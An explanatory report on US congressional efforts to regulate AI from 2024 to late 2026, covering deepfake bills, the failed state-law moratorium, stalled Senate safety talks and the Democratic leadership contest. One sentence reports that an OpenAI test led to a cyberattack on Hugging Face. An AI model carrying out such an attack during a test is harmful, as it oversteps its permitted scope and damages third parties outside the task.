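The White House has a better claim to credit for the law, though a smaller one than its allies suggest. Deseret News (2025) attributed the law largely to lobbying by Trump and First Lady Melania Trump. In the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Applauds the Passage* (2025), she said she was honored to have helped guide it through Congress. But the Senate had passed the bill without a dissenting vote before the Trumps returned to the White House, and leaders of both parties had put it in the December deal, which Trump then helped defeat. His family's support probably mattered most in the House, where the bill had never had a floor vote and Republican leaders decide what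 gets one.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act, a similar bill without that support, shows how much House leaders matter. The bill, from Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. Republican Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming blocked it in June 2024, and Schumer complained that "only one member" had stood in the way, Axios (2024) reported. The Senate passed it unanimously the next month, but the House never voted on it. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat who leads the House version, blamed the timing. She told the Washington Examiner that the bill had passed "at the end of 2024" (*Paris Hilton teams up with AOC*, 2026), but the House had had it for more than five months.

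The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again on 13 January 2026, during an uproar over sexual images that Musk's Grok chatbot had produced on X. The current text, as Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) summarizes it, lets victims sue anyone who knowingly made, shared or solicited such an image, if that person knew or recklessly disregarded that the victim had not consented. Labeling the image as fake is no defense. Damages are $150,000, or $250,000 when the image is tied to assault, stalking or harassment, and victims have ten years to sue.

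The bill has nearly 60 House cosponsors from both parties, and Johnson says he supports it. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) reports that four people working on the bill told Politico in July 2026 that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential campaign. The four were anonymous and wanted the bill to pass, so their account of the leaders' motives may be unreliable. The bill's lead House Republican, Laurel Lee of Florida, said publicly that she had "growing concern" about the delay and that Ocasio-Cortez's role should not be a barrier. Judiciary Committee chairman Jim Jordan called the bill very important but had no action planned.

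CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that Hilton, who has campaigned for the bill as a victim of leaked images and deepfakes, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote. In early December the Senate's text was still at the House desk rather than in committee, so Johnson could schedule a vote without Jordan. If he doesn't schedule one before this Congress ends in January, the sponsors will have to start a third time.

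### The privacy law

The roadmap endorsed a comprehensive privacy law in firmer terms than it used for any of these bills, but the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 never reached a vote in committee. Cantwell and Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed the bill. The House committee scheduled a markup for June and canceled it two minutes before the start. House Republican leaders and industry had opposed the bill. Axios reported that Majority Leader Steve Scalise had already had civil rights language on AI removed from the House text, which made the bill less attractive to Cantwell and others.

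Cantwell planned to take up the privacy bill with her committee's AI bills at the end of July. Cruz called the privacy bill aggressive regulation of the internet, while other senators worried about preemption of state laws and costs for small businesses. The committee marked up the AI bills without it. As chair, Cantwell could have scheduled a vote on it anyway, but winning that vote would not have solved the bill's problem in the House.

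### The complaint about missing votes

In August 2025 Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, and twelve other organizations wrote to Schumer, by then minority leader, encouraged by the Senate's 99-to-1 vote to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Demand Progress (2025) argued that technology companies tend to lose when Congress votes in public, but that "too often, including under your leadership", good bills die without a vote. The letter lists three. Two were antitrust bills that the Judiciary Committee had approved by wide margins in early 2022. Schumer did not bring them to the floor because he doubted they had the votes, though senators from both parties said at the time that they did. The third would have stopped police from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. It passed the House in 2024 but never got a Senate vote.

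Of the AI bills on specific harms, Klobuchar's two election bills fit the complaint best. They had cleared committee, and Schumer, who supported them, controlled the floor. A request for unanimous consent let Fischer block them alone, so no other senator had to take a position. To end debate over Republican objections, Klobuchar would have needed at least nine Republican votes, even with all 51 members of the Democratic caucus. She had a few Republican cosponsors, and nobody knows how many other Republicans would have voted against labeling AI-generated ads three months before an election. Still, the known opposition came from Republicans concerned about political speech, while several large technology companies endorsed the ban.

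The complaint is much weaker for the other bills. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act under Schumer, but the House let it die. The privacy bill never left committee in either chamber. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law without a recorded vote in the full Senate because senators negotiated until nobody objected.

The House's 409-to-2 vote on the Take It Down Act is consistent with the groups' view that such bills win when members must vote in public, but it is weak evidence because leaders usually schedule votes they expect to win. A vote on a bill with uncertain support would be a better test, and the groups had wanted such a vote from Schumer in 2022.

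## Attempts at a comprehensive AI law after control changed in 2025

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025. Thune became majority leader, Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Schumer, now minority leader, could no longer schedule votes. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, his first day back in office. The mood in Congress had already shifted from urgency about regulating AI to "a hands-off approach", according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024).

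The working group of four senators lost its central role. Its members still sponsored bills together, but other senators led the main talks on AI safety in 2026. In 2025 Congress argued mostly about whether states could keep making their own AI rules.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

At a hearing in May 2025, Cruz floated a moratorium on state AI laws, and some technology executives welcomed it. Sam Altman told Cruz that he could hardly imagine OpenAI complying with "50 different sets of regulation", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state and local laws was holding the industry back in its competition with China. State lawmakers and AI safety advocates called the moratorium a gift to the industry. It would have displaced state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

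The House passed a ten-year version that month as part of Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill. The Senate could pass such a bill by a simple majority, but its rules allow only provisions that affect the budget. Under Cruz's version, states that regulated AI would therefore have risked losing federal funds. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that some Republicans in Cruz's state objected because Texas had an AI law due to take effect in 2026. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called the provision "federal overreach" that would stop Texas from enforcing its protections against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

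On 29 June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a weaker version of the moratorium. It would have lasted five years, with exceptions for state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness. But Axios (2025) reported that states would have had to prove that those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That condition would have given companies grounds to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to save. The compromise had momentum until she withdrew, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn then approached Cantwell about an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1 on 1 July.

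Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025), so even Cruz voted to remove the provision he had championed. Republican opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. By the night before, four Republicans had come out against the moratorium: Blackburn, Susan Collins of Maine, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky. With the 47 members of the Democratic caucus they made 51, just enough to win, and other Republicans had little reason to vote for a provision that was going to be removed anyway. The dissenters had worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

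### The defense bill and the executive order

In September 2025 Cruz released a "sandbox" bill, which would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations. He was still interested in a moratorium but had not announced how he would advance it, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

In November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, as Schumer had wanted to do with his AI bills a year earlier. This attempt also failed, and the final bill left preemption out.

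On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, because a president cannot cancel a state law by order.

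Despite the order, California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more AI safety laws by September 2026, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). One has a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of new frontier models (the most advanced AI systems). The other creates a registry of AI auditors.

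### Proposals in the House

In 2026 some lawmakers tried to combine preemption with other federal measures. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which also covers CAISI and NAIRR, would override many state laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). States could legislate again afterwards unless Congress extended the ban, so the draft is much milder than the ten-year moratorium. A safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Some House Democrats wanted stricter rules. In September, Ro Khanna of California proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, while Ted Lieu called for "kill switch" requirements. Later that month, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady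 hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

### The talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

Cruz considered holding a Senate markup of AI bills on 29 July 2026. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reported that he told Politico the markup was for bills with "a real chance of passing into law". It also reported that he would probably want the administration's approval first. He canceled the markup, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

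Two events brought Congress back to AI safety. In July, an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were working on a bill and might introduce it the following week. Gold's sources thought no other AI safety bill had a chance before 2027.

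The senators had not published a text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, sets out the terms that Senate aides and others close to the talks had described to Reuters:

- Developers would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
- The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
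- The rules would apply only to the most capable models. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

The senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

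The draft went much further than Schumer's roadmap, which only asked committees to work out when testing before release might make sense. Thune's involvement is easy to understand, since his own 2024 bill would have required risk assessments from some companies. Cruz's involvement is more surprising, because in 2024 he had opposed even an institute that gave voluntary advice. Preemption may partly explain the change. He also described the bill narrowly, as one on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", leaving out cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI, the dangers that had set off the September debate.

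The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If companies did the testing, the government would have to rely largely on the developer's evidence when deciding whether to block a model. If CAISI did it, the office would need a much bigger budget than its predecessor had in 2024. California's new law relies on outside organizations instead, but a federal law that overrides state rules could cancel that system before it starts.

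On 9 September, Cantwell, still the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, voiced concerns about the talks. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the legislation should go. Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and he planned a closed briefing for members of both parties, much as Schumer had done in 2023. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

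Companies had more access to the talks than the public did. OpenAI lobbied openly for national safety requirements and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Gold reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were giving congressional staff comments on the unpublished draft. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) cites Punchbowl's sources as saying that disagreements with Anthropic at one point put a nearly finished agreement on hold. If they were right, a company that the bill would regulate delayed it before most citizens could read it. The complaint about Schumer's closed meetings applies more strongly to these talks, because they were about the wording of a law.

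The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the senators had no bipartisan agreement yet and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck" (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

### The AI Safety Board bill and the voluntary accord

That same day, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass the Democrats' AI Safety Board bill (the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026) by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, Warner's office told Belmore (2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate was about to leave until after the November election, and House leaders were not planning to legislate. The bill therefore had little chance of becoming law that week, but Warner's request put a Republican objection on the record five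 weeks before the election.

Also on 29 September, Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Trump and the companies agreed on a voluntary accord. Such an accord needs no vote in Congress, but the government cannot enforce it and a later president can drop it. The Senate draft would have given the government legal power to stop a release, subject to review by a judge.

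The administration already had another voluntary arrangement, a security framework for reviewing frontier models before wide release. It had outlined the framework to a handful of technology companies in August but had not published the details. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and the right asked for its release, LaCasse reported, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. Without the details, outsiders can't tell what the companies have agreed to or whether they are complying.

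### The contest to lead Senate Democrats

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with a 56-to-44 Senate majority, according to The Irish Times' *Chuck Schumer defeats Chris Van Hollen to keep US Senate Democratic leadership* (2026). On 12 November, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced that he would challenge Schumer for majority leader. A week later, John Hickenlooper wrote to both men that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI and that the next leader should have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), he called for outside evaluation of AI systems and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction.

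Van Hollen replied with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, liability for the risks they create, and limits on recursive self-improvement. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology until 1995. He cited the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust measure that Schumer had not brought to the floor in 2022, as one bill that deserved full Senate consideration.

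Van Hollen said the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Giella took this as an attack on Schumer's leadership, although Van Hollen also blamed the Senate's existing rules. The charge fits 2023 and 2024, when Schumer controlled the floor, better than 2025 and 2026, when Thune did. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg also criticized the closed forums the day before the vote.

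A spokesperson for Schumer told Giella that the senator had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI's risks to national security, workers and consumers. That sounds more ambitious than Schumer's approach in 2024, but the phrase could also describe a set of separate committee bills.

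Schumer beat Van Hollen by 38 to 12 in a secret ballot on 1 December, according to two people familiar with the results cited in ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). It was the first contested election for Senate Democratic leader in more than three decades. The result is weak evidence of what Democrats think of Schumer's work on AI, because ABC News described the contest as a test of the party's ideological divide and Van Hollen talked about economic populism afterwards.

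### The proposed committees and the forums

Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both wanted a new congressional committee on AI. Hickenlooper suggested a select committee of senators with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology, while Van Hollen preferred a bipartisan joint committee of House and Senate members. Ben Ray Luján had proposed a select committee in September to coordinate AI policy, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wanted such a committee to hold hearings on subjects from national security to AI's energy use, according to *Gallego urges Senate leadership to establish bipartisan Senate Select Committee* (Office of Senator Gallego).

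The forums were an earlier attempt to coordinate AI work across committees, but they left the drafting to the committees. In July 2023 Schumer predicted a package within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. But the working group had no formal authority over the committees and couldn't compel testimony, amend a bill or send one to the floor. Once it had published the roadmap, it depended on the committee chairs to act.

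A select committee could do more, depending on what powers the Senate gave it. The Senate's Intelligence Committee, for example, can approve bills, while its Special Committee on Aging can only study and recommend. Hickenlooper's letter doesn't specify the new committee's powers, but says it would "complement" the existing committees. With subpoena power, it could demand documents from AI companies, whereas the forums could hear only from people who accepted an invitation. Regular public hearings would also address much of the criticism of the forums' secrecy.

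Van Hollen's joint committee might catch disagreements between the chambers earlier, which would be useful because the House has twice received the DEFIANCE Act from the Senate and has yet to vote on it. Van Hollen wanted the committee to develop legislation and hear a range of experts, but joint committees usually study issues and leave legislation to other committees. Without the power to send bills to the floor, Van Hollen's committee would depend on the existing committees, as the working group did.

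Those committees may not want a new panel competing with them. In the House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu have been pushing for a select committee with subpoena power, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries is reportedly open to it. LaCasse noted that they might struggle to win over Democrats whose committees already oversee AI. In the Senate, Cruz and Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, both had reservations about a new panel. As of 20 November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

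By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. On 4 December the Associated Press published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, so they will need at least four Republicans to end debate on a contested bill, compared with nine in 2024. They will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.
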